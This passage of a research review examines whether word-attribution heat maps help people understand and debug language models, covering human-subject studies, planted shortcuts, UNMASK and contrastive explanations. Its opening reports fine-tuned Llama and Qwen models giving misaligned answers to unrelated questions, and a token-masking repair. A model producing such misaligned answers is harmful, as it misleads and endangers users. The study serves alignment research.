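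The researchers then trained a smaller Llama model on the same answers but excluded the highest-scoring 40% of tokens from the task loss. The tokens stayed in the text, so the model could read them but didn't learn to produce them. The table shows how often the models gave misaligned answers to eight unrelated questions, based on 100 answers to each question, judged by GPT-4o.

| | Llama | Qwen |
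|---|---|---|
| Training on all tokens | 8.6% | 4.5% |
| 40% of tokens left out at random | 8.0% | 6.4% |
| 40% with the highest scores left out | 0.4% | 0.1% |

Masud and Parvez call the study preliminary. They used small models, one subject area and one training run per condition, and collected no human feedback. The random comparison also omits the same number of tokens but removes less learning, because tokens with high scores tend to be harder for the model to predict. The repaired model may have stayed well behaved partly because it learned less overall, although it predicted medical terms only slightly worse than the model trained with random omission, which counts against this explanation. A stronger test would omit low-scoring tokens that are equally hard to predict.

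## What people conclude from highlighted words, from 2020

Many of these repairs depend on a person reading a model's word scores and deciding what is wrong with the model. Even faithful scores are of little use if that person draws the wrong conclusions from them. From 2020, several experiments tested whether seeing the scores helps people understand a text model. Mostly it didn't, or it helped only while the scores were shown.

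### Predicting a model's answers

The standard way to test whether people understand a model is to ask them to predict what it will do. Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim described two versions of this test in 2017. In forward prediction, people study some of the model's answers and then predict its answers to new inputs. In counterfactual prediction, they see one input with the model's answer and predict the answer to an edited version. This second task is close to what a tester does when choosing which word to change.

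Such a test can easily give misleading results. LIME's explanations indicate the predicted probability, so people who see one for a test question can read the answer from it. If the model is usually right, people can also succeed by answering the question themselves and ignoring the model. If they are allowed to skip questions, as in the 2018 experiment with anchors, a method can get a high score from a few easy cases.

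Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tried to avoid all three problems. They recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One model labelled excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted from a table of personal details whether someone had a high income. The forward test had four steps:

1. Participants studied 16 examples with the correct labels and the model's answers.
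2. They predicted the model's answers to 16 or 32 new inputs, half of which it had got wrong.
3. They went back to the first 16 examples, this time with explanations.
4. They predicted the answers to the same new inputs again.

The counterfactual test also had two rounds of predictions, and people saw explanations of the original inputs only in the second. Across both tests, people predicted 62.7% of the review model's answers correctly before they saw any explanations. The table shows how many percentage points the explanations added.

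| Explanation | Film reviews | Incomes |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 |
| Anchors | +1.7 | +5.0 |
| Most similar stored example | +3.7 | +1.7 |
| Edits that lead to the opposite answer | −1.9 | +5.3 |
| All four combined | +3.8 | +0.3 |

Only LIME's gain on incomes was statistically reliable. The margins of error were about ten points, so LIME could have made people anywhere from nine points worse to eleven points better at predicting the review model. Hase and Bansal also report that showing people similar examples improved counterfactual prediction by 9.5 points, but this figure combines reviews and incomes. They made 20 such comparisons, and about one would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance alone.

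No group repeated the test without explanations, so practice may account for part of any improvement. This makes LIME's gain on incomes less certain and the lack of a clear gain on reviews more convincing.

One test question shows why an explanation of one text may not help people predict the model's rating of another. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. The edited version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid", and the model rated it as negative. The anchor was "bittersweet", so people couldn't use it to predict the rating of a sentence without that word. LIME gave all three replaced words weights below 0.04, which suggested that changing them would not affect the rating. People got only 7 of 13 predictions right after seeing an explanation.

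Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for the model's answer. For reviews, LIME got the highest average, 4.8, and anchors got 3.9. These ratings didn't predict accuracy: a rating of 5 instead of 4 went with a change of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. Developers therefore can't find out whether an explanation works by asking people to rate it.

### Editing hotel reviews

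Participants couldn't test their ideas on the model, and some said they had trouble remembering what they had learned from the 16 examples. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) addressed both problems in an experiment with models that tell fake hotel reviews from genuine ones.

Their 173 participants, recruited on Mechanical Turk, first guessed the model's prediction for a review. They then had three minutes to edit the review so that the model became less confident or changed its prediction, and they saw the effect of each edit within seconds. The edits could not alter the guest's experience, so participants could change "My husband and I" to "We" but could not add that the staff had been unfriendly. Every two reviews with highlighted words were followed by one without highlights, which tested what people had learned. Each person worked on 30 reviews in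 total.

People can identify fake reviews only about 60% of the time, while the two models were right 88% and 90% of the time. Arora and colleagues chose the task partly because people do poorly at it, so participants would have few opinions of their own to confuse with the model's reasons.

The first model added up a fixed weight for each word, and the highlights showed these weights, so they were guaranteed to be faithful to the model. Participants who could see the highlights changed the model's verdict on 36.7% of reviews, compared with 8.2% for a group without highlights. On reviews shown to both groups without highlights, the rates were 16.0% and 15.0% respectively. The group that had learned from the weights lowered the model's confidence by three points more, although the paper's text and table are inconsistent about whether this difference is significant at the 5% level. Neither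 group guessed the model's verdicts much better than chance.

Correct scores were therefore not enough for people to learn how even a simple model works, partly because the model's prediction depends on the sum of many weights. Arora and colleagues cite an experiment in which people could predict the output of a linear model with two inputs but not one with eight.

The second model was BERT. Some participants saw highlights from LIME or integrated gradients. Others saw highlights based on the weights of a linear model, which the researchers had trained to reproduce BERT's predictions on about 13,700 more hotel reviews. The linear model's predictions matched BERT's 88% of the time. One group also received a list of the linear model's 20 most heavily weighted words for each label.

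| Explanation of BERT | Verdicts guessed correctly | Verdicts changed, highlights visible | Verdicts changed, highlights hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 15.0% | 12.4% |
| LIME | 56.4% | 14.4% | 7.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 23.6% | 13.6% |
| Weights of the linear imitation | 60.5% | 32.2% | 21.3% |
| The same weights and the word list | 55.7% | 40.6% | 31.6% |

None of the explanations reliably helped people guess the verdict. With the highlights hidden, only the group with the word list changed significantly more verdicts than the group without explanations.

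The list is a global explanation, and its advantage may come from its format, since 40 words are probably easier to remember than a pattern spread over 20 highlighted reviews. Arora and colleagues didn't test a list made from averaged LIME scores or integrated gradients, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the linear imitation and how much from having a list.

Hiding the highlights is also a stricter test than debugging requires, since developers can look at the scores while they work. When people could see the highlights, integrated gradients raised the share of changed verdicts from 15.0% to 23.6%. LIME didn't help, even though 67% of the first words people replaced in the LIME group were among the most strongly highlighted fifth of the review. Editing the words LIME highlighted lowered BERT's confidence less than editing words highlighted by the other methods.

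### Misreading a heat map

In a heat map, a stronger colour means a higher score. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) tested whether people read the colours this way in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, using 50 crowd workers and 150 sentences from English reviews. They coloured the words at random and asked the workers to rate, from 1 to 7, how important one word in each sentence had been to the model. Random colouring let them separate the effect of the colour from the effect of the word itself.

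The researchers then fitted a statistical model that adds up a separate curve for each possible influence, such as colour or word length, and allows for people who tend to give high ratings. Colour had by far the largest effect. Ratings also rose with a word's length up to about eight letters, probably because a longer word has a larger coloured area. Words in short sentences and words with a strong emotional meaning got higher ratings too, and participants gave higher ratings as the session went on.

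Schuff and colleagues repeated the study with 25 German speakers and a model that supposedly checked facts. Word length, sentence length and the order of the sentences mattered again, and so did a word's position in its sentence and whether it was capitalised. A third study had 60 new participants and used real integrated-gradients scores for a sentiment model. Besides the colour itself, only word length had an effect in all three studies.

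Some participants confused the model's reasons with their own. One rated a red full stop only 3 because they saw no reason for it to matter. This error is especially harmful in debugging, where the goal is to find words that matter to the model but shouldn't, because a reader who dismisses a surprising highlight won't report it.

The third study also tested two corrections. One replaced the colours with a bar above each word. All bars had the same width and a scale from 0 to 1, so a long word didn't get a larger mark than a short one. This removed the effect of word length.

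The other correction kept the colours but adjusted their strength. A program used the statistical model from the first study to predict which words people would overrate or underrate. It made the overrated words paler and the underrated words darker, and repeated this until the predicted error was small. For "Great people!", the program removed 95% of the predicted error. With real readers, the adjusted colours stopped ratings from rising during the session, but word length still distorted the ratings, in a different way from before. Neither correction removed most of the other effects.

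*Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) examines whether the colour of one word changes how important people think the word next to it is. If "New" is dark and "York" is pale, for example, readers might think "York" is more important than its own colour suggests. The researchers showed 100 crowd workers sentences from Wikipedia, coloured by random scores in one experiment and by SHAP scores in another.

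Neighbouring words did affect a word's rating, depending on whether the two formed a common phrase. With random scores, the rating moved towards the score of the word to the left if the two belonged together, as in "New York". If they didn't, the rating moved away from that score, so a pale word seemed even less important next to a dark one. With SHAP scores, the effect within phrases came from the word on the right and could go in either direction. This makes the effect hard to correct for, and the paper doesn't test a correction. Jacovi and colleagues question whether heat maps should score single words at all.

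These distortions are small compared with the effect of colour, and some of the distortions from neighbouring words were only just significant at the 5% level. Neither study asked people to look for faults, so it is unclear how often misreading a colour would make someone miss one.

### Trusting tools without understanding them

Training in machine learning doesn't necessarily prevent such mistakes. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, observed 11 data scientists and surveyed another 197. The study used a table of census data instead of text, but one of its two tools was SHAP, which people also use to score words. The other was a model made of curves, one for each column, that users can view directly.

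The researchers deliberately introduced problems into the data. For instance, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age, which caused the predicted income to jump at that age. They then asked the 11 data scientists questions that should have led them to the problems. The table shows the results for the four problems.

| Problem in the data | Data scientists who noticed |
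|---|---|
| Missing ages filled in with the average | 4 of 11 |
| The same information in two columns | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours divided into arbitrary ranges | 3 of 11 |
| Three names for the same type of employer | 1 of 11 |

The second problem also occurs in text. When two columns contain the same information, a scoring method can divide the importance between them, so each looks less important than the information is. Integrated gradients did this with the words "brilliant" and "superb".

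All 11 people used one of the tools, so the study doesn't show whether they would have found fewer problems without it. It gives clearer evidence that they trusted the tools too much. Few participants could accurately describe what the charts showed, even after a tutorial. Some trusted the tools because they were publicly available and produced charts. Participants also leaned towards putting a model into use after noticing something suspicious about it, even when the researchers showed them manipulated explanations that made no sense. More experienced data scientists were less likely to do this.

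*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites conflicting results from other experiments. In some, explanations increased people's trust even when they were wrong, and in others, nonsensical explanations reduced it. Trust is a particular concern when developers ask users to correct a model that is already in use. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni point out that developers then have to consider users' trust, frustration and expectations, both during and after the feedback.

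### How correct do the scores have to be?

Baer and colleagues measured understanding instead of trust. Researchers often prefer one scoring method to another because it does slightly better on an automatic test of faithfulness, but the improvement matters in practice only if people learn more from the better scores. To test whether people do, Baer and colleagues needed explanations whose correctness they could set exactly.

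They used synthetic time series, not text. Each series was a random zigzag line with either a peak (class A) or a valley (class B) added to it. The zigzags had peaks and valleys of a similar size, so it was hard to tell which one had been added. A heat map highlighted the part of the line that supposedly determined the classification. In a fully correct explanation, the highlight covered the added peak or valley exactly. In the others, the researchers moved the highlight sideways so that it covered only 85%, 70% or 55% of the added peak or valley.

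The study divided its 200 participants into four groups, one for each level. They classified 20 series and learned the AI's answer after each one, then classified 20 more without feedback. They could see the heat map throughout, but still had to work out whether a peak or a valley meant class A. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

| Correctness of the explanations | Average share of answers predicted correctly | People who named the right pattern afterwards |
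|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

People were significantly less accurate when explanations were 70% or 55% correct than when they were fully correct, but the difference between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. Accuracy was almost the same at 70% and 55%, probably because most people were already close to guessing at 70%. Small gains in correctness may therefore not help users if the explanations are poor to begin with.

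Participants differed widely, which the averages don't show. With fully correct explanations, 23 of 51 participants predicted at least 80% of the answers, and many of the others did little better than chance. When the explanations were 70% or 55% correct, nobody predicted more than 75% of the answers. Only 12 of the 23 successful participants could name the pattern. The other 11 may have found it hard to put into words, or learned to use the heat map without understanding the rule.

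People were also poor judges of their own understanding. When the explanations were 55% correct, 37% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although the group's predictions were barely better than guesses. When the explanations were fully correct, 59% agreed, and those who rated their understanding higher tended to predict somewhat better. At the lower levels of correctness, people's ratings were almost unrelated to how well they predicted.

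These numbers don't transfer directly to text. Readers know what words mean, which may help them notice a wrong highlight but may also lead them to accept one that merely looks sensible. The study had no group without explanations, so the near-chance results could mean that poor explanations contained too little information or that they drew attention to the wrong place. The simulated AI also always followed the correct rule, whereas someone debugging a text model has to recognise when accurate scores reveal a bad rule. Baer and colleagues suggest testing this by varying the correctness of the model and of its explanations separately.

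## Searching for planted and unknown shortcuts, from 2021

Baer and colleagues knew exactly how correct their explanations were because they had invented the rule behind them. With an ordinary text model, nobody knows the rule, so nobody can tell what a heat map has missed. From 2021, researchers addressed this problem by planting a shortcut in the training data. If tests show that a model has learned the shortcut, faithful scores should highlight it, and researchers can count how often they do. Planted shortcuts also offered a way to test how informative scores are for models produced by real training, a question the impossibility theorems had left open.

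### How to plant a shortcut

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) begins with a sentence from a film review that contains the name "eastwood". For the same BERT model, the length of the gradient ranked the name as the most important word, gradient times input and LIME ranked it as the least important, and integrated gradients ranked it in the middle. These conflicting rankings would not have helped a developer who suspected that the model relied on actors' names.

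To find out which method to believe, they planted shortcuts made of artificial words, written #0 and #1, that occur nowhere in normal text. There were three types:

- Single word: #0 means the first label and #1 the second.
- Word in context: #0 and #1 have these meanings only if a third artificial word is also in the text.
- Ordered pair: both words are in the text, and the one that comes first determines the label.

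The last two types resemble real shortcuts such as "3 out of 10" in a film review, where "3" means little on its own and the order matters. The test has five steps:

1. Take random texts from a real dataset, insert the artificial words at random places, and set each label according to the shortcut, regardless of the text's meaning. Add these texts to the original data, which makes it 20% larger.
2. For the two-word shortcuts, also insert one of the words into some of the original texts without changing the label, so that the word alone predicts nothing.
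3. Train one model on the mixed data and another of the same design on the original data.
4. Test both on new texts that all contain the shortcut.
5. Score the words of these texts and check whether the planted words come out on top.

The fourth step is a counterfactual test of the whole model. The models trained on the original data got 50% of these texts right, which is chance, while those trained on the mixed data got at least 99.7%. Inserting words that always contradicted the text's original label gave very similar results. The models trained on the mixed data had clearly learned the shortcut, but their average accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 points, so an ordinary test would not have revealed it.

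In 2021, Maximilian Idahl and colleagues also argued for injecting such decoys to measure how much explanations help with debugging, but they reported no experimental results. At about the same time, Yilun Zhou, who also worked on ExSum, and colleagues deliberately altered training data. According to Bastings and colleagues, Zhou's team worked mainly with images and ran one text experiment, which tested how faithfully attention weights point to words known to go with a label.

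### Which scores put the planted words first

Bastings and colleagues used single sentences from film reviews, full film reviews and Wikipedia comments, of which 9% were toxic. They trained an LSTM and a BERT model on each dataset with each shortcut, and measured two things. For a shortcut of k words,

precision = (number of planted words among the k highest-scoring words) / k

rank = how far down the list one has to go to find all the planted words

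Both are averages over all the test texts. The second measure is useful because precision ignores how far down the ranking a missed word is. If a method ranks one word of a pair first and the other 25th, its precision is 0.5, the same as if it had ranked the other word third. But a person reading the heat map would probably find the pair only if the other word was third.

The next table shows precision, averaged here over the three datasets. LIME used 3,000 altered copies of each text. Integrated gradients used the best-performing baseline for each model, which was all zeros for the LSTM and the mask symbol for BERT.

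| | Single word | Word in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, length of the gradient | 77% | 51% | 53% |
| LSTM, gradient times input | 100% | 60% | 87% |
| LSTM, integrated gradients | 100% | 78% | 86% |
| LSTM, LIME | 100% | 78% | 77% |
| BERT, length of the gradient | 99% | 95% | 99% |
| BERT, gradient times input | 43% | 45% | 43% |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 80% | 57% | 60% |
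| BERT, LIME | 99% | 75% | 75% |

Scoring words by the length of the gradient worked best for BERT and worst for the LSTM. The LSTM result is consistent with Murdoch and Szlam's work, in which gradients produced poor phrase lists for LSTMs. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's gradients are less noisy because each of its layers also passes its input on unchanged. Two of them, Ebert and Filippova, later used gradient length to group film reviews.

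A method that found single-word shortcuts could also fail on shortcuts involving two words. On the LSTMs, gradient times input always found the single word, but in full film reviews its precision was only 35% for a word in context. A researcher who had tested only the single-word shortcut would have recommended this method.

Small technical choices mattered as much as the choice of method. Averaging the components of BERT's gradient instead of taking its length reduced precision to between 34% and 46%. With the all-zero baseline that Sundararajan and colleagues had proposed, integrated gradients on BERT did exactly as well as gradient times input, regardless of the number of steps. This is possibly because BERT rescales its input vectors, so a shrunken version of a text gives much the same output as the text itself and the path from zero adds no information. LIME improved a lot when the number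 of altered copies rose from 100 to 1,000. It usually worked better when it replaced words with the symbol for unknown words than with the mask symbol, probably because the mask symbol didn't appear when BERT was trained on the task.

These conditions favour a scoring method. The planted words fully determine the label and have no other use, whereas "no" in a hypothesis is common and often a legitimate clue. A method that fails here will probably do badly on real shortcuts too, but passing doesn't guarantee that it will find them. Each result also comes from a single training run. Bastings and colleagues left out shortcuts such as word overlap and sentence structure because they doubted that a person could recognise even a simple grammatical rule from a dozen heat maps.

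### Confirming a suspicion and discovering a fault

Every test text in this experiment contained the shortcut, and the researchers knew which words to look for. A developer who suspects a particular word can create the same conditions by choosing texts that contain it, checking its score and then replacing the word. Without a suspicion, the developer has to come across texts that contain the shortcut and then recognise it as a fault.

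Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied this harder task. They used only images, which were X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photos of dogs. In the training images of one class, they planted a cue, which was a small text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To check whether a model had learned the cue, they added it to images the model had assigned to other classes. They called the model faulty if more than 85% of these images switched to the cue's class and normal if fewer than 10% did.

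They then measured the visual similarity of the heat maps. Values of 0.2 to 0.4 indicate weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. The table gives the results for integrated gradients and the tag.

| Heat maps compared | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty model on images with the tag, and an ideal map that marks only the tag | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Normal model on images with the tag, and the same ideal map | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
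| Faulty and normal model on images without the tag | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.39 |

The first row shows that the method can confirm a suspected tag, though not equally well for all images. The second row is more worrying because the normal models' heat maps also marked the tag, even though those models didn't use it. For dogs, they marked it nearly as strongly as the faulty model's heat maps did. Someone who trusted the heat map would have reported a fault that didn't exist. For the blurred background, none of the four scoring methods was reliable even when the researchers knew what to look for.

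The third row represents an inspector who doesn't know about the tag and happens to see only images without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heat maps give no warning in this case. But a similarity of 0.35 is weak by their own guideline, so the two models' maps did differ. The better argument for their conclusion is that an inspector normally has only one model and can't make this comparison. A map of an image without the tag also can't mark the tag, so nothing would show the inspector what was wrong.

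They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some were warned about possible shortcuts. The participants saw heat maps, scores for named concepts such as "stripes", the training images that most influenced the prediction, or only the predictions. The table gives the median answers.

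| Shown to participants | Normal model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only people who had both the warning and the concept scores rejected the faulty model, and someone has to name a concept before it can be scored. Without a warning, heat maps lowered the median answer for the faulty model from 4 to 3, a difference Adebayo and colleagues report as statistically significant. Their claim that no method was effective without a warning is therefore slightly too strong. But 3 is a neutral answer, and a developer who is undecided about a faulty model may well release it.

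The numbers don't carry over to text, because they depend on the visual similarity of images and because a highlighted word is easier to name than a highlighted patch of an X-ray. Scores for the words of an input still can't reveal a cue that the input doesn't contain, since this limit doesn't depend on the type of data. Text also has counterparts to the blurred background, such as sentence length or the overlap between two sentences, which no single word represents. The false alarms may or may not occur with text, since Bastings and colleagues didn't report how high the planted words scored in models that ignored them.

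*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is a reply whose subtitle claims that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. It proposes a way to measure this effectiveness that allows comparisons between all types of explanation.

### Scoring the words of training examples

If the cue isn't visible in the text under inspection, it may be visible in the training data. Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, combine word scores with a search for influential training examples. For a given test text, a program first finds the training examples that affected the model's answer most. It either estimates how the answer would change if an example had counted for more during training, or simply looks for examples with similar internal vectors. It then scores the words inside those examples. One version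 uses the gradient of the influence:

score of a training word = ∂(influence of the example on the answer) / ∂(the word's vector)

Finally, the program lists the words that rank highest in the most examples. If a model wrongly labels the tweet "yo! that's sick" as toxic, the influential examples might include "shut up!" with the exclamation mark highlighted, which suggests that the punctuation caused the error.

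The researchers tried this on 100 film reviews that contained ratings such as "6/10". Setting the rating to 1 in positive reviews and to 10 in negative ones changed 38% of their BERT model's answers, so the model relied on the ratings. The researchers checked how often a number from 1 to 10 was among the five highest-scoring words. This happened in 64% of the reviews with gradients alone and in 78% with integrated gradients. The six combinations ranged from 48% to 99%, and three of them did better than integrated gradients.

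The combination had a clearer advantage with word overlap, the shortcut that McCoy and colleagues had studied. In their test items, every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, so highlighting some of the words can't show that overlap matters. In the training examples, some words occur in only one of the sentences, so it is evidence of the shortcut if the highlighted words are always shared ones. The best combination highlighted a shared word in 80.9% of cases, compared with 16.7% for a random choice.

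Pezeshkpour and colleagues also looked for shortcuts that nobody had reported. In a model that detects toxic tweets, they found suspicious words and punctuation marks and tested them by masking. Masking "you" changed 13.6% of the predictions and masking "!" changed 7.6%, compared with 1.8% for a random word. Masking "white" changed 33.3%, but "white" may be partly a legitimate clue, because "trash" was also among the suspicious words and the two together form an insult.

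For a model that answers yes/no questions about a passage, the influential examples often had the same structure as the question, such as "Is X the same as Y?" Rewording the question as "Is X and Y the same?" should not change the answer, but it did in 10% of cases. Changing it to "Is X different from Y?" should reverse the answer, but it did so in only 23% of cases.

Nine graduate students then searched for planted words in film reviews. The planted words were neutral adjectives, common first names, or "he" and "she", and they were associated with positive or negative reviews in the training data. Each student saw ten misclassified reviews per task and could test new sentences on the model.

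| Shown to students | Planted words found | Sentences tried | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influential training examples | 3.7% | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 31.6% | 22.1 | 8.2 |
| Influential training examples, with words scored by plain gradients | 47.0% | 28.6 | 10.1 |

Each method was used in only nine attempts, so the gap between 31.6% and 47.0% could easily be chance. But the students found many of the words without knowing them in advance, whereas people in the dog study mostly failed to find an unknown cue. The students had more help, though. They knew that the fault was a link between certain words and the label, saw reviews on which the model had failed, and could run counterfactual tests. Those with the most useful explanations ran the most tests.

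In tests by Bastings and colleagues, averaging the components of the gradient had worked badly for BERT. They point out that Pezeshkpour and colleagues used this method, so word scores alone might have done better with a different setting. Pezeshkpour and colleagues say the biggest limitation of their work is that someone has to supply test texts in which the shortcut causes errors. Developers who don't know the shortcut can't deliberately collect such texts, but they might be able to use errors reported by users.

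### UNMASK

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, reverse the order of the search. Instead of scoring words and looking for a pattern, their program has a language model suggest patterns and then tests whether the classifier uses them. It proceeds as follows:

1. GPT-4o reads small batches of training examples without their labels and proposes superficial patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false for any text, such as "the hypothesis contains *no*, *not* or *never*".
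2. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the code matches the description, and the program removes duplicates.
3. The program runs every pattern on the labelled examples. It keeps those that go with one label more often than chance would explain, confirms them on examples it had set aside, and selects the ten best.
4. It checks whether the classifier gives the suspected label too often when the cue is present.
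5. It removes the cue from some texts and measures the effect on the classifier.

The fourth step uses only examples whose true label is not the suspected one. If a hypothesis with "never" really is a contradiction, the answer "contradiction" is correct and doesn't show whether "never" was the reason. If it isn't a contradiction, the cue and the truth point in different directions. The program therefore compares two rates:

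r_present = share of "contradiction" answers where the cue is present and the true label is different

r_absent = share of "contradiction" answers where the cue is absent

Here is an example with invented numbers. Of 50 hypotheses that contain a negation but are not contradictions, the classifier calls 9 contradictions, so r_present is 18%. Of 200 hypotheses with neither a negation nor a contradiction, it calls 12 contradictions, so r_absent is 6%. (The second group should leave out real contradictions too, because correct answers would otherwise raise its rate.) Together, the classifier made this error on 21 of 250 examples, or 8.4%. The test statistic is the difference between the rates divided by its standard error:

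z = (0.18 − 0.06) / √(0.084 × 0.916 × (1/50 + 1/200)) = 2.7

The program requires significance at the 1% level, or a z of about 2.3, so this cue would pass. But the classifier could be making more errors on hypotheses with negations for some other reason, for example because they are longer.

To address this, the fifth step has GPT-4o rewrite the text to remove the cue without changing the true label. The code checks that the cue is gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the new text without being given the expected answer. A cue counts as exploited if rewriting lowers the probability of the suspected label by more than three percentage points on average and the drop is statistically significant. A person checked 100 accepted rewrites and found that 94 had kept their true label.

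### What it found

For natural language inference, GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns, and the program selected ten. BERT exploited nine of them and RoBERTa six. The table shows five of the ten. The odds ratio is the factor by which the cue raises the odds of the label in the data. The changes in probability are apparently for BERT.

| Cue | Suspected label | Odds ratio | Change in probability | Exploited by |
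|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | True | 3.5 | −15.0 points | Both |
| Hypothesis much longer than premise | Open | 3.3 | −11.1 points | Both |
| Negation in the hypothesis | False | 2.9 | −7.9 points | Both |
| "Is" or "there" in the premise, "no" in the hypothesis | False | 5.4 | −6.8 points | BERT |
| "Always" in the premise, "never" in the hypothesis | False | 10.0 | −7.4 points | Neither |

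All ten cues had passed the fourth step for both models, so a developer who stopped there would have concluded that RoBERTa relied on four cues that failed the counterfactual check.

Ravuru and Srivastava use the last row to argue that a strong pattern in the data need not affect the model, but the evidence is weak. The change of 7.4 points is almost as large as the one for negation, yet it comes from only 27 texts. They calculate that a test that small would detect such an effect only about a third of the time.

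The program also often removes several cues in one rewrite, so the measured change is an upper limit on the effect of each cue. In the paper's main example, it replaces "neither" and "no one" with "cannot" and "unknown". The code accepts this because its list of negations doesn't include "cannot". The rewritten sentence still contains a negation, so the test may understate how much the model relies on negation.

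In comments from the CivilComments dataset, both models exploited all ten cues, most of which were mentions of religion, ethnicity or sexual orientation. These mentions covered six of the eight identity groups that people had marked in the data, but not men or women. Insults such as "idiot" had the largest effect of the ten cues, and they are a good reason to call a comment toxic.

The results for film reviews are harder to accept, because the program seems to have missed a real fault. It selected ten patterns for full reviews, tested eight, and found that BERT exploited none. Ravuru and Srivastava consider this correct because all the patterns were words of praise or criticism, which are legitimate evidence. But none of the ten concerned numerical ratings, a shortcut that Pezeshkpour and colleagues and Ebert and colleagues had both found with word scores in the same collection of reviews.

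### Does it do better than word scores?

UNMASK does not use word scores at any step. Ravuru and Srivastava compare it with three other ways of finding cues: counting which single words go with a label, the same counts with their statistical checks added, and a language model's suggestions without those checks. They repaired a BERT toxicity classifier using each set of cues and measured its accuracy on the group of comments where it did worst. UNMASK's cues gave 71.8% with one repair method, compared with 68.2% for the best alternative, but 66.0% with another, compared with 69.3% for simple word counts.

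None of the alternatives uses word scores either. Ravuru and Srivastava describe a method by Tianlu Wang and colleagues that compares word scores across datasets. They object that it needs a dataset without the shortcut, but they didn't run the method. So there is no direct evidence that UNMASK finds more shortcuts than word scores do.

Each approach has found things the other would probably miss. UNMASK can express "the hypothesis is much longer than the premise", which no set of word scores represents. It can't find a cue that GPT-4o doesn't propose or can't write as code, whereas word scores can point to a name like "charles" that nobody would have suggested. GPT-4o's training data also presumably included years of research on negation and word overlap in inference data, so finding those cues again is a weak test of discovery. Planting a shortcut that appears in no publication would be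 a fairer test, and researchers could give both methods the same model and the same number of guesses.

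## Tracing errors of generative models to words in the prompt, from 2022

The models in the previous sections mostly choose from a short list of labels. Errors are harder to trace in a generative language model, which writes text one token (a word or word part) at a time. A 200-token answer results from 200 choices, each from a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, so anyone scoring the input must first decide which choice to explain. The prompt may be thousands of tokens long, which is too long to read as a heat map of single words. Each token the model writes also becomes part of its input at the next step, so a scoring method can assign importance to the model's earlier output as well as to the prompt.

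### Why this word and not another

The language model GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) found that ordinary methods such as gradient times input usually give the highest score to the last word before the output, here "from". That word matters because it calls for a verb ending in "-ing", but "crying" and "walking" end that way too, so its high score doesn't explain why the model preferred "barking" to them.

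Yin and Neubig therefore explain the choice between two tokens, the one the model wrote (the target) and an alternative (the foil). Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, had earlier done something similar for the labels of text classifiers. The quantity to be explained is a difference between two logits, which are the numbers a model gives to the possible tokens before softmax turns them into probabilities:

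Δ = logit(target) − logit(foil)

Softmax makes the target exp(Δ) times as probable as the foil, so a difference of 2 means that the target is 7.4 times as probable. The usual scoring methods work with Δ in place of a single output. Occlusion, for example, becomes

scoreᵢ = Δ(x) − Δ(x without word i)

The following invented numbers show what this changes.

| Input | Logit of "barking" | Logit of "crying" | Difference |
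|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Without "from" | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Without "dog" | 3 | 3.5 | −0.5 |

Ordinary occlusion gives "from" a score of 4 and "dog" a score of 3. The contrastive score is 2.5 for "dog" and 0 for "from", because removing "from" lowers the model's scores for both verbs equally. In Yin and Neubig's own example, "dog" favoured "barking" over "crying", and "stop" favoured "barking" over "walking".

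They tested the method on pairs of sentences in which grammar determines the right word. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", "teenagers" rules out "herself". For GPT-2 and a similar model, contrastive scores generally ranked the deciding word higher than ordinary scores did. Ordinary scores didn't always beat random numbers. The advantage of contrastive scores tended to grow when the deciding word was further from the output. This tests plausibility, since a model can arrive at "themselves" without using the word a grammarian would point to.

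Ten machine learning graduate students then read unfinished sentences and chose which of two tokens GPT-2 had given a higher probability. GPT-2 was wrong in half the cases.

| Scores shown | Correct choices | Correct choices when GPT-2 was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 48.3% |
| Gradient times input | 64.0% | 49.8% |
| Gradient times input, contrastive | 65.6% | 52.3% |
| Occlusion | 63.1% | 47.3% |
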